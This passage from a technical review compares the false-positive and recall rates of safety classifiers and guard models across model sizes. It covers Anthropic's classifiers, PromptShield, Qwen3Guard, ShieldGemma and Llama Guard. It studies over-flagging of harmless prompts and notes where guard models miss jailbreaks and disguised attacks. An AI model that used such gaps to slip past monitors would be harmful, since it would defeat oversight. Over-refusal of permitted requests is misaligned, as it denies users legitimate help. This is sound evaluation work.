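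The comparison also depends on which prompts count as harmless, because two classifiers that refuse the same share of WildChat may refuse different shares of real traffic. The rebuilt 2025 system and the first exchange classifier that Cunningham and colleagues tested had the same refusal limit on WildChat, but they refused 0.073% and 0.038% of production traffic, respectively. Some of the difference may come from the users, because the systems guarded different Claude models. But a gap that large could hide or exaggerate a moderate benefit from a larger classifier.

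Those production figures also come closest to testing classifier size on live traffic. The rebuilt system used a smaller model to read the answers, while the later exchange system used a classifier built on Claude 3.5 Haiku. Refusals fell, but the design had also changed, so it is unclear how much of the drop came from the larger model.

Anthropic's evidence is also limited because neither paper gives parameter counts, and both present the size comparisons as charts without the underlying numbers. Readers can see that a larger classifier did better but can't work out how much recall a doubling in size adds, or whether the benefit was levelling off at the largest sizes tested. Both attack sets were fixed, so the larger classifier's advantage might grow or shrink against human attackers who could probe both classifiers for weeks. All the evidence comes from one developer, which trained the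 classifiers, built the tests and sells the models.

### Prompt injection from 61 million to 8 billion parameters

The closest independent test is of prompt-injection detectors, which don't assess whether content is harmful. In *PromptShield*, Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned six open models on the same 20,000 examples, about half of them attacks. The researchers, most of them at the University of California, Berkeley, reported recall at four strict false-positive rates. Their test set had about 24,000 items, drawn from different sources than the training set and with differently worded attacks.

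| Base model | Parameters | Recall at 1% false positives | At 0.5% | At 0.1% | At 0.05% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN-T5-small | 61 million | 7.6% | 4.7% | 3.1% | 2.6% |
| DeBERTa-v3-base | 184 million | 43.2% | 40.5% | 31.5% | none |
| FLAN-T5-base | 223 million | 70.7% | 62.9% | 34.7% | 20.8% |
| FLAN-T5-large | 751 million | 55.6% | 46.3% | 40.6% | 35.7% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1 billion | 67.3% | 44.5% | 30.8% | 22.3% |
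| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | 94.8% | 87.8% | 65.3% | 47.5% |

("None" means that no usable threshold gave so low a false-positive rate.)

Unlike Anthropic's charts, these figures allow a comparison of false-positive rates at roughly equal recall. The 1-billion-parameter Llama catches 44.5% of attacks at a false-positive rate of 0.5%. The 8-billion-parameter Llama catches slightly more, 47.5%, at a rate of 0.05%, so it flags a tenth as many harmless prompts. At a recall of about two-thirds, the false-positive rate is 1% for the smaller model and a little over 0.1% for the larger one.

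The factor of ten is rough. Jacob and colleagues accepted thresholds whose actual false-positive rate came within a quarter of the target, so the true factor could be nearer six. The test set is also small for such strict limits. At 0.05%, the rate is based on at most a dozen flagged harmless prompts. The researchers chose the thresholds using the test data, which they say in retrospect was a mistake. All six models had the same advantage, so this shouldn't much affect their ranking, but the thresholds may give different false-positive rates on new traffic.

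Below a billion parameters, the pattern is much less consistent. FLAN-T5-base beats a model from the same family that is more than three times its size at false-positive limits of 1% and 0.5%, but loses to it at 0.1% and 0.05%. Their curves cross, which violates the assumption needed for a general claim about size. FLAN-T5-base also beats the 1-billion-parameter Llama model at every limit except the strictest. Differences in training may explain some of these results, because the researchers updated all the weights of the smaller models but only a small set of added weights for the two Llama models. However, they trained the FLAN models the same way, so this difference doesn't explain the crossing within that family.

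The fairest comparison is between the two Llama models, and the larger one does much better at every false-positive limit. More training data can make up for smaller size, since the smaller Llama did about as well with 20,000 training examples as the larger did with 1,000. It is uncertain how far these results apply to harmful content. Injected instructions often have a recognisable form, whereas telling a permitted chemistry question from a forbidden one requires knowledge of chemistry. A larger model might help more with such questions, but this experiment can't show that.

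### Tests that vary size but use other measures

*Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026) covers a much wider range of sizes, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Wu and Wei trained probes on the internal activations of 20 open models from five families, with the same tasks and the same numbers of labelled examples for each. Wei works at Anthropic and took part in both of its classifier studies, so this evidence is only partly independent.

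Their measure is the probe's error, defined as 1 minus the AUROC. With up to a million labels, the error followed a power law:

E(N) = A · N^(−α)

N is the model's size in billions of parameters, A is the predicted error at 1 billion, and α sets how fast the error falls as models grow. The Qwen2.5 family's error in telling true statements from false ones fell from 0.18 at 0.5 billion parameters to 0.056 at 72 billion. The fitted α was 0.22, so each doubling in size cut the error by about 14%.

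At that rate, halving the error takes a model about 23 times as large, but the required increase varies widely between model families. For Qwen3.5, each doubling in size cut the error by 24%, so a model about six times as large would halve it. For Ministral-3, each doubling cut the error by only 7%, which implies a model hundreds of times as large, far outside the range of 3 to 14 billion parameters that the researchers tested. A provider might therefore gain more by switching families than by moving to the next size up.

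The same form of law fitted all six tasks, with different constants. Two of the tasks, harmful requests and jailbreaks, are directly relevant to over-refusal. Each harmful request in these sets has a harmless twin that keeps as many of its words as possible. A question about printing banknotes at home, for example, is paired with one about printing stage money. To do well, a probe has to separate the twins by meaning rather than react to alarming words.

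Wu and Wei also found that larger models needed fewer labels. A probe on the smallest Qwen2.5 model needed about 8,200 labels to get halfway from chance to its best performance at judging truth, while a probe on the largest needed about 240. If fine-tuned classifiers behave similarly, an experiment that trains every model size on the same amount of data may put small models at a disadvantage that more data would partly remove.

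These results don't translate directly into a provider's false-positive rate. In the prompt-injection test, for example, DeBERTa had a higher AUROC than the smaller Llama (0.976 to 0.960) but caught only 43% of attacks at a 1% false-positive rate, against Llama's 67%. The probes also read the model they guard, so testing them at larger sizes means using a larger guarded model. A provider chooses that model for other reasons, whereas it chooses a separate classifier's size only for safety and cost.

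Studies of separately trained guard models have also found gains from size, again without fixing the false-positive rate. *ReasoningShield* (2025), which looks for unsafe content in the reasoning that some models write out before they answer, applied one training method to Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The F1 score rose only from 0.873 at 3 billion parameters to 0.901 at 72 billion, where each item took about 30 seconds to judge. Because this is an F1 score, the gain could be quite different at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. *GuardReasoner* (2025) tested each of several model sizes with several combinations of training data and reported that larger models and more data both improved the detection of harmful prompts.

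The models in *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) are the closest outside counterpart to Anthropic's system. They are constitutional classifiers with 0.8 and 4 billion parameters, and their weights are public. The developers recommend the larger model where stronger recall on ambiguous or adversarial prompts is worth some delay, but they say the family's purpose is not to report a scaling curve. Other researchers could use the public weights to set both models to the same false-positive rate on ordinary conversations and compare what each catches.

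## Do larger open guard models flag fewer harmless prompts?

Within a family of open guard models, the larger ones often flag somewhat fewer harmless prompts. Most of the improvement comes between the smallest model and the next size up, and published results differ little above about 4 billion parameters. Although many scores have been published, the evidence is limited because many developers report only F1 at a default threshold, and F1 can rise even when a model flags more harmless prompts.

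### How alike are the models in a family?

Models in the same family can differ in more than size, but two families come close to a controlled experiment. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) describes a single collection of 1.19 million labelled examples, which the Qwen team at Alibaba used to fine-tune Qwen3 models with 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters. *ShieldGemma* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes how Google fine-tuned Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, using the same data, learning rate and number of training steps for all three. The data consisted of about 10,500 examples plus some added variations.

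In the other families, the models differ in more than size. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), from another group at Alibaba, introduces two guard models with the Qwen3 design, but the 0.6-billion-parameter model was trained on the outputs of the 8-billion-parameter one. The two Llama Prompt Guard 2 models, with 22 and 86 million parameters, start from different base models, according to Meta's model card, *Llama-Prompt-Guard-2-86M*. They also have a narrower task than the rest, detecting attempts to override a model's instructions whether or not the request is harmful.

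OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20b and 120b are less different than you would expect from their names. The larger model has 117 billion parameters and the smaller has 21 billion, but they use only 5.1 billion and 3.6 billion of them for any one token, according to the model card, OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b*. The larger model therefore has more than five times as many parameters in total, but only about 1.4 times as many active at once.

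*Granite Guardian* (Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues, 2024) introduced IBM's guard models with 2 and 8 billion parameters. *Poly-Guard* (2025), a collection of tests based on written safety policies, includes results for later Granite Guardian models with 3 and 5 billion.

The table gives results by model family. AUPRC is the area under the precision-recall curve, and "F1 only" marks scores at a default threshold, which are the least informative about false positives. The Qwen3Guard results come from the YuFeng-XGuard developers' tests, which included XSTest and OR-Bench prompts. Strict and loose are two settings of the same Qwen3Guard model.

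| Family | Parameters | Test set | Metric | Result, smallest to largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 | 22M, 86M | Meta's private set, English | Recall at 1% false positives | 88.7%, 97.5% |
| Granite Guardian | 3B, 5B | Poly-Guard, human resources at Apple | False-positive rate | 27.3%, 8.8% |
| Granite Guardian | 3B, 5B | Same | Recall | 83.2%, 68.0% |
| ShieldGemma | 2B, 9B, 27B | ToxicChat | AUPRC | 0.778, 0.782, 0.811 |
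| ShieldGemma | 2B, 9B, 27B | OpenAI's moderation set | AUPRC | 0.887, 0.907, 0.886 |
| Qwen3Guard, strict | 0.6B, 4B, 8B | XSTest | F1 only | 0.857, 0.899, 0.908 |
| Qwen3Guard, strict | 0.6B, 4B, 8B | OR-Bench | F1 only | 0.082, 0.097, 0.100 |
| Qwen3Guard, loose | 0.6B, 4B, 8B | XSTest | F1 only | 0.846, 0.877, 0.893 |
| Qwen3Guard, loose | 0.6B, 4B, 8B | OR-Bench | F1 only | 0.126, 0.220, 0.215 |
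| YuFeng-XGuard | 0.6B, 8B | XSTest | F1 only | 0.916, 0.944 |
| YuFeng-XGuard | 0.6B, 8B | OR-Bench | F1 only | 0.418, 0.419 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 20b, 120b | ToxicChat | F1 only | 0.799, 0.793 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 20b, 120b | OpenAI's moderation set | F1 only | 0.829, 0.829 |

### Families with more than an F1 score

The Prompt Guard result is the easiest to interpret, because Meta held the false-positive rate at 1% for both sizes. On datasets that Meta had kept out of training, the smaller model missed 11.3% of the attacks and the larger missed 2.5%. This gap is hard to see in their AUROCs, which were 0.995 and 0.998.

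If the scores follow the bell curves used earlier, the larger model could match the smaller one's 88.7% recall at a false-positive rate between 0.1% and 0.2%, depending on whether one fits the curves to the recall figures or the AUROCs.

Size may not explain all of the difference between the two models. Meta attributes the smaller model's much lower multilingual AUROC (0.942 against 0.995) to its base model, which was trained only on English. The first version of Prompt Guard was the same size as the 86-million-parameter model but caught only 21.2% of attacks at the same false-positive rate, so changes in training made a far bigger difference than size did.

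The gap between the two sizes also depends on how much disruption a provider will accept. Meta's *Prompt Guard* documentation describes the smaller model's attack-prevention rate as "slightly lower". This matches a second test on simulated tasks for AI agents, where the smaller model prevented 78.4% of attacks and the larger 81.2% at thresholds that reduced the agents' usefulness by 3%. The smaller model took about 19 milliseconds to classify a prompt, compared with 92 for the larger.

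In the part of *Poly-Guard* that covers human resources at Apple, the 5-billion-parameter Granite Guardian model flagged 8.8% of harmless items, compared with 27.3% for the 3-billion-parameter model, but its recall was also 15 percentage points lower. The lower false-positive rate alone doesn't make the larger model the better classifier, because a higher threshold on the smaller model would also have reduced both its false-positive rate and its recall.

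Most of the fall in the share of harmless items flagged, from 27.3% to 8.8%, seems to come from a stricter standard for flagging, and the rest from better separation of harmful and harmless items. This estimate assumes that each model's scores for the two kinds of item follow bell curves. The published rates fit curves about 1.6 standard deviations apart for the 3-billion-parameter model and about 1.8 apart for the 5-billion model. If we lowered the larger model's threshold until it caught 83.2% of harmful items, as the smaller model does, it would flag about 20% of the harmless ones. The estimate is rough because the published rates are averages over 13 categories of risk, which may each have their own curves.

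ShieldGemma allows a comparison that doesn't depend on a default threshold. The model answers yes or no to the question of whether a text breaks a given rule, and Zeng and colleagues turned the probabilities of those two words into a score:

score = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

They could then vary the threshold and plot precision against recall. The area under that curve is the average precision over all levels of recall:

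AUPRC = ∫ P(R) dR, with R running from 0 to 1

Here P(R) is the precision at recall R. On the same test set, a higher AUPRC means fewer wrong flags for the same number of correct ones, averaged over the whole curve. Like the AUROC, the AUPRC can hide how a model performs at any one threshold. It also depends on the test set's share of harmful items, as precision does.

On this measure the three ShieldGemma models score about the same. The largest does best on ToxicChat, but the 9-billion-parameter model does best on OpenAI's moderation set and on both of the developers' own test sets. The average AUPRC over all four sets is 0.839 for the smallest model, 0.850 for the middle one and 0.847 for the largest. Zeng and colleagues say the larger models handle new kinds of text slightly better, but that this needs further testing.

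The choice of metric can change the ranking. On the developers' own prompts, the 27-billion-parameter model has the highest F1 (0.830, against 0.825 for the smallest) and the lowest AUPRC (0.883, against 0.887). These F1 scores use the best threshold for each model, so a badly chosen default threshold cannot explain the disagreement. The differences are small enough that they might be due to chance.

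A model more than 13 times as large gained surprisingly little. Wu and Wei found that probes on larger models needed fewer labels, which suggests that a training set of about 10,500 examples should favour the 27-billion-parameter model. Disagreement about the labels may explain the small gain. If reasonable people differ on whether a prompt breaks a rule, a more capable model cannot match the test's answers much better than a small one. Zeng and colleagues warn that their models may be too conservative, and they advise users to adjust the thresholds.

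ShieldGemma dates from 2024, and *ShieldGemma 2* (2025) offers no newer comparison for text because it describes a model for moderating images. Meta followed Llama Guard 3, also from 2024, with Llama Guard 4. The 12-billion-parameter Llama Guard 4 scored lower than the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 on the Qwen team's English prompts (an average F1 of 0.759 against 0.794), but the two models differ in too many other ways for this to show the effect of size.

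### Strict and loose modes in Qwen3Guard

Qwen3Guard labels each item safe, controversial or unsafe. A provider blocks both controversial and unsafe items in strict mode, but only unsafe items in loose mode. Both modes use the same model and verdicts, so they act as two thresholds and give two points on one ROC curve. Strict mode flags everything that loose mode flags and usually more, so switching to it can raise recall and the false-positive rate but cannot lower either.

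The Qwen team introduced the middle verdict, "controversial", after finding that doubling the share of safe examples in the training data made the model more permissive, so that it passed some borderline items it had previously called unsafe. The team used this effect to find the borderline items. They split the training data in half and trained two models on each half, one with extra safe examples and one with extra unsafe examples. Each pair of models then labelled the half it had not seen, and the team marked an item "controversial" if the two disagreed.

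The same observation helps to explain why default thresholds are hard to compare, since the mix of training examples can move a model's cut-off.

In the Qwen team's English tests, the choice between strict and loose mode often affected F1 scores much more than model size did. On Aegis, a dataset labeled by a strict standard of what is unsafe, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 0.914 in strict mode and 0.760 in loose mode. On OpenAI's moderation set, which uses a more permissive standard, it scored 0.688 in strict mode and 0.813 in loose mode. Within the same mode, the smallest and largest models differed by less than 0.01 on Aegis and less than 0.04 on OpenAI's set.

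This affects the averages that the Qwen team reports for English prompts, which are 0.881, 0.893 and 0.900 from the smallest model to the largest. Each average uses whichever mode scored higher on each of seven datasets. A provider cannot do that with live traffic, because it has to choose a mode before it knows which prompts are harmful. With loose mode throughout, the averages are 0.846, 0.862 and 0.863, so going from 4 to 8 billion parameters adds only 0.001. Two of the seven datasets, SimpleSafetyTests and HarmBench, contain only harmful prompts, so a model that flagged everything would score a perfect 1 on them.

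Size helped more in other languages. On a set of prompts in about 40 languages, the average F1 scores were 0.748, 0.816 and 0.850, again using the better mode for each language. The higher scores could mean that the larger models caught more harmful prompts, wrongly flagged fewer harmless ones, or both.

The Qwen team also released streaming versions, which judge an answer token by token. To avoid spurious flags, the system stops an answer only when it classifies two tokens in a row as unsafe or controversial. The middle-sized streaming model did best on English text. From the smallest model to the largest, average F1 was 0.863, 0.891 and 0.883 on prompts, and 0.792, 0.818 and 0.811 on answers.

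A provider with a strict limit on false positives, such as 0.1%, may need a threshold that neither of the two modes provides. It could try to estimate the probability behind each verdict, as *TWGuard* did, and set its own threshold.

### Estimating false positives from F1 on OR-Bench and XSTest

An F1 score does not reveal how many harmless prompts a model flagged, but it limits how many there could have been. Rearranging the formula for F1 gives

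(FP + FN) / TP = 2 / F1 − 2

The left side is the number of wrong decisions for each harmful item caught. When a test set has far more harmless prompts than harmful ones and the model catches most of the harmful ones, nearly all of those wrong decisions are false positives.

Qwen3Guard's F1 scores on OR-Bench, whose safe prompts sound alarming, imply that in loose mode the 0.6-billion-parameter model made about 13.9 wrong decisions (false positives or missed harmful prompts) for each harmful prompt it caught. The 4-billion model made about 7.1 and the 8-billion model about 7.3. If the three models caught similar shares of the harmful prompts, going from 0.6 to 4 billion parameters roughly halved the false positives, and going from 4 to 8 billion did not reduce them further.

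In strict mode the figures were 22.4, 18.6 and 18.0, a drop of about a fifth. The largest model in strict mode made more wrong decisions per catch than the smallest did in loose mode. A provider that wanted to flag fewer harmless prompts would gain more by switching to loose mode than by paying for the larger model, although it would also catch fewer attacks.

If the developers used all of OR-Bench's roughly 80,000 safe prompts and its 600 toxic ones, these figures imply false-positive rates of at most about 10%, 5% and 5% in loose mode, and at most about 17%, 14% and 14% in strict mode. The actual rates could be lower because some of the wrong decisions may have been harmful prompts that the models missed.

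Results on XSTest are similar. It has 200 unsafe and 250 safe questions, so if the developers used the full set, the scores imply false-positive rates of at most about 27%, 18% and 16% in strict mode, and about 29%, 22% and 19% in loose mode. The true rates could be lower and may not fall as steadily as these limits do.

The YuFeng-XGuard paper also reports results for Qwen3Guard on three collections of jailbreak prompts. In strict mode, the larger models appear to be slightly better both at catching attacks and at avoiding false positives, so they did not reduce false positives by catching fewer attacks. Average F1 on the attacks rose with model size, from 0.920 to 0.929 to 0.937, while wrong decisions on OR-Bench fell.

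In loose mode, the larger models seem to protect less well against disguised requests. The F1 score on BreakShell, a collection of attacks, fell from 0.779 to 0.703 to 0.682 as model size increased. Strict mode, which only adds flags, raised all three scores to about 0.95, so missed attacks must account for most of the shortfall in loose mode. The larger models still caught more of the plainly harmful requests in SimpleSafetyTests than the smallest one did. The fall in false positives on OR-Bench probably reflects both more accurate classification and a greater tendency to label disguised attacks as merely controversial.

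The two YuFeng-XGuard models perform similarly, and the smaller was trained using the larger, so comparing them doesn't show how size would affect models trained independently. On OR-Bench, both made about 2.8 wrong decisions per harmful prompt caught. The larger model did better on XSTest, with a false-positive rate of at most about 9%, versus at most about 15% for the smaller. On attack prompts, the larger scored only slightly higher (0.976 versus 0.972), and on ToxicChat the smaller scored higher (0.744 versus 0.711).

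The difference between the YuFeng-XGuard and Qwen3Guard families is much larger than any difference within either family. At 0.6 billion parameters, YuFeng-XGuard made about a fifth as many wrong decisions per harmful prompt caught on OR-Bench as Qwen3Guard did in loose mode. Both use the Qwen3 architecture, so training and thresholds must explain the gap.

### How F1 can rise along with false positives

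*Qwen3Guard Technical Report* includes one set of results with precision and recall for all three model sizes, on the task of recognising whether an answer refuses the user's request. A false positive here is an ordinary answer that the model mistakes for a refusal. Precision, recall and F1 are calculated the same way as for harmful content, and these results show how F1 can mislead.

On the WildGuardTest dataset, the largest model had a slightly better F1 score than the smallest (0.900 versus 0.894). Its recall was higher (98.6% versus 96.8%), but its precision was slightly lower (82.7% versus 83.1%).

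Suppose the test contains 1,000 real refusals. The smallest model catches 968 of them and misses 32. Its precision is 83.1%, meaning that 83.1% of its flags are correct, so it raises about 968 / 0.831 = 1,165 flags, of which 197 are wrong. The largest model catches 986 and misses 14. Its precision is 82.7%, so it raises about 986 / 0.827 = 1,192 flags, of which 206 are wrong.

| | Smallest model (0.6B) | Largest model (8B) |
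|---|---|---|
| Refusals caught | 968 | 986 |
| Refusals missed | 32 | 14 |
| Ordinary answers flagged | 197 | 206 |
| F1 | 0.894 | 0.900 |

The larger model missed fewer than half as many refusals but wrongly flagged about 5% more ordinary answers. F1 rose because it counts misses and false positives equally, and the larger model avoided 18 misses while adding 9 false positives. In a filter for mostly harmless traffic, the extra false positives would matter more to users.

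The larger model may still be the better classifier with a lower threshold, but we can't tell from one point on each ROC curve. The results also don't support a general rule that larger models produce more false positives. On XSTest's answers, the 4-billion-parameter model made fewer false positives and fewer false negatives than the smallest model, while the largest made about 19% more false positives than the smallest.

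### A guard model without a threshold

Unlike the other guard models, the gpt-oss-safeguard models read a policy supplied by the provider and reason about the text at length before giving a verdict. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) compares the two sizes on three tests. In the internal test, the models had to apply several policies to a text at once, and an answer counted as correct only if every label was right. The larger model was correct 46.3% of the time and the smaller 43.6%. On public data, the two had the same F1 on OpenAI's moderation set, and the smaller model scored 0.006 higher on ToxicChat.

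None of these figures separates false positives from misses. A model can fail the multi-policy test by flagging something harmless or by passing something harmful, so the larger model's lead of 2.7 percentage points could come from fewer errors of either kind. The small difference in active parameters may partly explain the close results.

These models also give a provider less control over the balance between the two errors. The AI software company Mozilla.ai has a tool for running various guard models, and its documentation page *gpt-oss-safeguard* explains that the tool returns no score for this family because the model produces a verdict instead of a calibrated probability. Without a score, the provider has no threshold to adjust. It can rewrite the policy to permit more, but must then test the new wording on harmless traffic to see how many false positives remain.

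## Why do some tests rank smaller guard models above larger ones?

A smaller guard model can outscore a larger one when most of the test prompts are harmful and the smaller model flags more prompts, both harmful and harmless. The larger model may score higher on mostly harmless traffic. This difference in flagging explains why the larger model in Meta's Llama Guard 3 family scored much lower than the smaller one. It doesn't explain a similar result for Google's ShieldGemma, which may depend on how the researchers ran the models.

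*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) compared ten open guard models at their default settings on 1,445 prompts, 935 that should be refused and 510 that should be allowed. Young expected larger models to do better, but the smaller model scored higher in both families that had two sizes of the same version. Llama Guard 3 judged 59.9% of the prompts correctly with 1 billion parameters and 48.4% with 8 billion. ShieldGemma scored 62.4% with 2 billion parameters and 54.7% with 9 billion. The 95% confidence intervals don't overlap in either pair, so the differences are unlikely to be due to chance in which prompts were sampled.

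Young suggests that larger models may overfit, meaning they memorise patterns specific to their training data or to public benchmarks and learn less that applies to other prompts. Young didn't vary the training to test this hypothesis.

### How accuracy rewards flagging

About 65% of Young's prompts were harmful, so a rule that refused every prompt would have scored 64.7%. That is higher than seven of the ten guard models scored, including all four in the size comparisons.

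Young also published separate results for harmful and harmless prompts. The table assumes that each model flagged every harmless prompt it didn't pass. Its last two columns are simple arithmetic on the published rates and don't appear in the paper.

| Model | Accuracy in Young's test | Harmful prompts caught | Harmless prompts flagged | Recall divided by false-positive rate | Accuracy if 90% of prompts were harmless |
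|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 59.9% | 57.6% | 35.9% | 1.6 | about 63% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 48.4% | 21.8% | 2.7% | 8.1 | about 90% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 62.4% | 44.9% | 5.7% | 7.9 | 89.4% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 54.7% | 32.2% | 4.1% | 7.9 | 89.5% |

The smaller Llama Guard caught more than twice as many harmful prompts as the larger one but flagged 13 times as many harmless ones. In a set of 900 harmless and 100 harmful conversations, the smaller model would block about 323 harmless conversations and catch 58 harmful ones, while the larger model would block about 24 and catch 22. Neither is a good filter. The smaller model is more accurate overall only when harmful prompts make up more than about 48% of the total.

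The larger model's higher ratio could come from a stricter threshold alone. To compare the two models roughly, we can assume the same bell curves as before. The published rates then imply that harmful and harmless scores are about 1.15 standard deviations apart for the larger Llama Guard and 0.55 apart for the smaller. If we raised the smaller model's threshold until it also flagged 2.7% of harmless prompts, it would catch only about 8% of harmful ones, compared with 21.8% for the larger model. The larger Llama Guard is therefore probably the better classifier, but with a much stricter threshold.

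This doesn't work for ShieldGemma. The two models have almost the same ratio, and with 90% harmless prompts their accuracy is practically equal. The bell curves slightly favour the smaller model, because they are 1.45 standard deviations apart for it and 1.28 for the larger one. If the larger model flagged 5.7% of harmless prompts, as the smaller one does, it would catch about 38% of harmful prompts, compared with the smaller model's 44.9%.

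That difference could be due to chance, because the false-positive rates are based on only about 29 flagged prompts for the smaller model and 21 for the larger. Still, nothing in Young's data suggests that the larger ShieldGemma is better, which is consistent with its developers' finding that all sizes perform about the same.

### Outputs that were neither "refuse" nor "allow"

The table may overstate some false-positive rates, because a model that doesn't pass a harmless prompt hasn't necessarily flagged it. Young used rules to convert each model's output into a decision to refuse or allow, but some outputs fit neither. Two of the ten models sometimes answered the user's request instead of judging it.

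The results for one of those two, the 5-billion-parameter Granite Guardian 3.2, suggest that such outputs counted as errors. It correctly refused 49.9% of harmful prompts and wrongly allowed 12.5%, leaving 37.6% unaccounted for. It allowed 65.7% of harmless prompts and refused 25.7%, leaving 8.6% unaccounted for.

If some of the smaller Llama Guard's outputs were also unreadable, its true false-positive rate is below 35.9%. To match the larger model's ratio of about 8, that rate would have to be only about 7%, which would mean that about four-fifths of its apparent false positives were unreadable outputs.

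A guard model could wrongly flag more than a third of the 510 harmless prompts, but that seems unlikely. The set seems to consist of 500 prompts from ordinary conversations and ten written for the study, so such a result would be remarkably poor. A user might not notice the difference between a mistaken flag and an unreadable verdict, since a provider that can't read the verdict still has to block or pass the prompt.

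### Templates and definitions of harm

A guard model takes its input in a particular template, which usually contains the rules and a request for a verdict. To measure the template's effect, Young ran five models with seven templates each on all 1,445 prompts. The accuracy of the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard varied by only 1.0 percentage point, and the smaller Llama Guard's varied by 3.3. ShieldGemma 2B's accuracy varied by 20.7 points, from 48.6% with a generic template to 69.3% with a template designed for a different model.

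This range is far larger than the 7.7-point gap between the two ShieldGemma sizes. With the generic template, the smaller model would have scored below the larger model's 54.7%. Young left the larger ShieldGemma and the larger Llama Guard out of this experiment to avoid testing two models from the same family, so we don't know how much a different template would change their scores.

The experiment also doesn't show why some templates worked better. One template may have helped ShieldGemma recognise harm, or it may only have made the model more likely to flag any prompt. On a test with so many harmful prompts, flagging more of them could raise accuracy a lot. Under the bell curves used above, lowering the threshold could raise either ShieldGemma model's accuracy above 75% without improving how well it separates harmful from harmless prompts.

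A model's score also depends on whether its rules match the test's definition of harm. About 700 of Young's 935 harmful prompts are jailbreak prompts from two public collections. Llama Guard checks text against a list of harm categories, and a jailbreak prompt that sets up a role-play but doesn't yet ask for anything dangerous may not fit any of them. ShieldGemma covers only sexually explicit content, dangerous content, hate, and harassment.

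Some prompts that Young wrote for the study have even less to do with these rules. In one, a customer asks for a refund after the return period because of a death in the family. Passing this request is correct under a guard model's own rules, but Young lists it as an attack. A larger model that applied its rules more accurately could therefore score lower than a smaller one that flagged prompts more or less at random. This might have contributed to the Llama Guard result, but testing it would require relabelling the prompts according to each model's rules.

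Label errors in a test set can hurt one model's score much more than another's. *GuardReasoner* reports that correcting the labels in one test set raised the F1 score of its own 1-billion-parameter model from 72.4% to 85.5%, but raised that of the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 only from 53.1% to 54.7%. However, the developers of the model that gained more made the corrections themselves.

### New prompts and possible contamination

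Young wrote 145 new prompts to test the guard models on material they couldn't have seen in training. Qwen3Guard-8B, which had the highest overall accuracy, fell from 91.0% on the 1,300 public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones. One possible reason is contamination, in which test prompts, or close copies of them, end up in a model's training data. The model may then recognise a prompt without having learned to judge similar ones. Young notes that the results can't prove contamination, because the new prompts also differ in style.

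The new set also has a higher proportion of harmful prompts, at 93% (135 prompts) compared with about 62% in the public set. Accuracy on the new prompts is therefore almost the same as recall, which puts models that flag few prompts at a disadvantage.

For the larger Llama Guard, this difference explains nearly all of the drop. If the model caught the same share of harmful prompts and passed the same share of harmless ones in both sets, its accuracy would fall by about 24 percentage points. It actually fell by 26. For Qwen3Guard-8B, by the same calculation, the difference explains only about 3 of the 57 points.

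Contamination could account for much of the remaining drop in Qwen3Guard's accuracy, but so could harder prompts or disagreements about what counts as harmful. The scoring may also have contributed to the drop. Qwen3Guard has a third verdict, "controversial", for borderline prompts, but Young mentions only safe and unsafe labels when describing the scoring rules for this kind of output. If the rules treated "controversial" as unreadable, Qwen3Guard would have lost the most points on borderline prompts, and many of the new prompts are borderline.

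A classifier doesn't need to be very capable to score well on test data that resembles its training data. *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* (2025) tested a random forest, a simple classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees. The random forest used only the individual words in each prompt, but on such data it was competitive with guard models based on language models.

None of this evidence supports overfitting as the reason smaller models ranked higher. If larger models had memorised the public benchmarks, we would expect them to lead on the public prompts and lose that lead on the new ones, but the results don't follow that pattern.

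| Family | Public prompts, smaller model | Public prompts, larger model | New prompts, smaller model | New prompts, larger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 60.9% | 51.1% | 51.0% | 24.8% |
| ShieldGemma | 66.2% | 57.5% | 27.6% | 29.7% |

The smaller model did better on the public prompts in both families. The larger ShieldGemma was ahead by only three prompts on the new set, where overfitting should have hurt it most. The smaller Llama Guard led on both sets, as we would expect of a model that flags far more often.

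### The same models in other tests

*TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested both pairs on 1,993 prompts in English and Chinese, and the larger models did better. The smaller Llama Guard 3 had an F1 score of 48.4% and the larger 73.1%, while the two ShieldGemma models scored 49.4% and 60.5%. The largest model also scored highest in the three other families with more than one size, though in one of them by only 0.03 percentage points. About 57% of the prompts were harmful. The harmless ones came from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and a majority vote of three language models decided most of the labels.

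This contradicts Young's ranking but doesn't settle whether larger models do better. Flagging every prompt would give an F1 score of roughly 70%, and even the larger Llama Guard barely beats that. On a subset of requests disguised by encoding, the larger Llama Guard still scored higher on the prompts themselves (55.0% to 37.1%), but the smaller one scored higher on the reasoning and answers written in response. Its F1 score on the reasoning was 44.6%, compared with 1.9% for the larger model. A model that flags almost nothing has an F1 score close to zero, however few harmless items it blocks.

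The ShieldGemma results are harder to reconcile. Wu and colleagues found that both sizes flagged far too much harmless content, but in Young's test both passed about 95% of harmless prompts and missed more than half of the harmful ones. In *TRACE*, the smaller model's recall was higher than its precision, so its precision must have been below its F1 score of 49.4%. Since more than half of the prompts were harmful, prompts flagged at random would have been harmful more often than the ones it flagged.

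A guard model that performs worse than random probably isn't working as its developers intended. The two studies may have used different templates or interpreted the model's answers differently. Either difference could affect one size more than the other, so neither ranking is strong evidence of how size affects ShieldGemma's performance.

An earlier test also favoured the smaller Llama Guard. In *Poly-Guard*, the collection based on written safety policies, it had an average F1 score of 0.485, compared with 0.423 for the larger model. The collection is about half harmful by design, so flagging half the items at random would score about 0.5, higher than either model. The smaller model's recall was between 44% and 53% in every subject area, and its F1 scores were close to those of random flagging.

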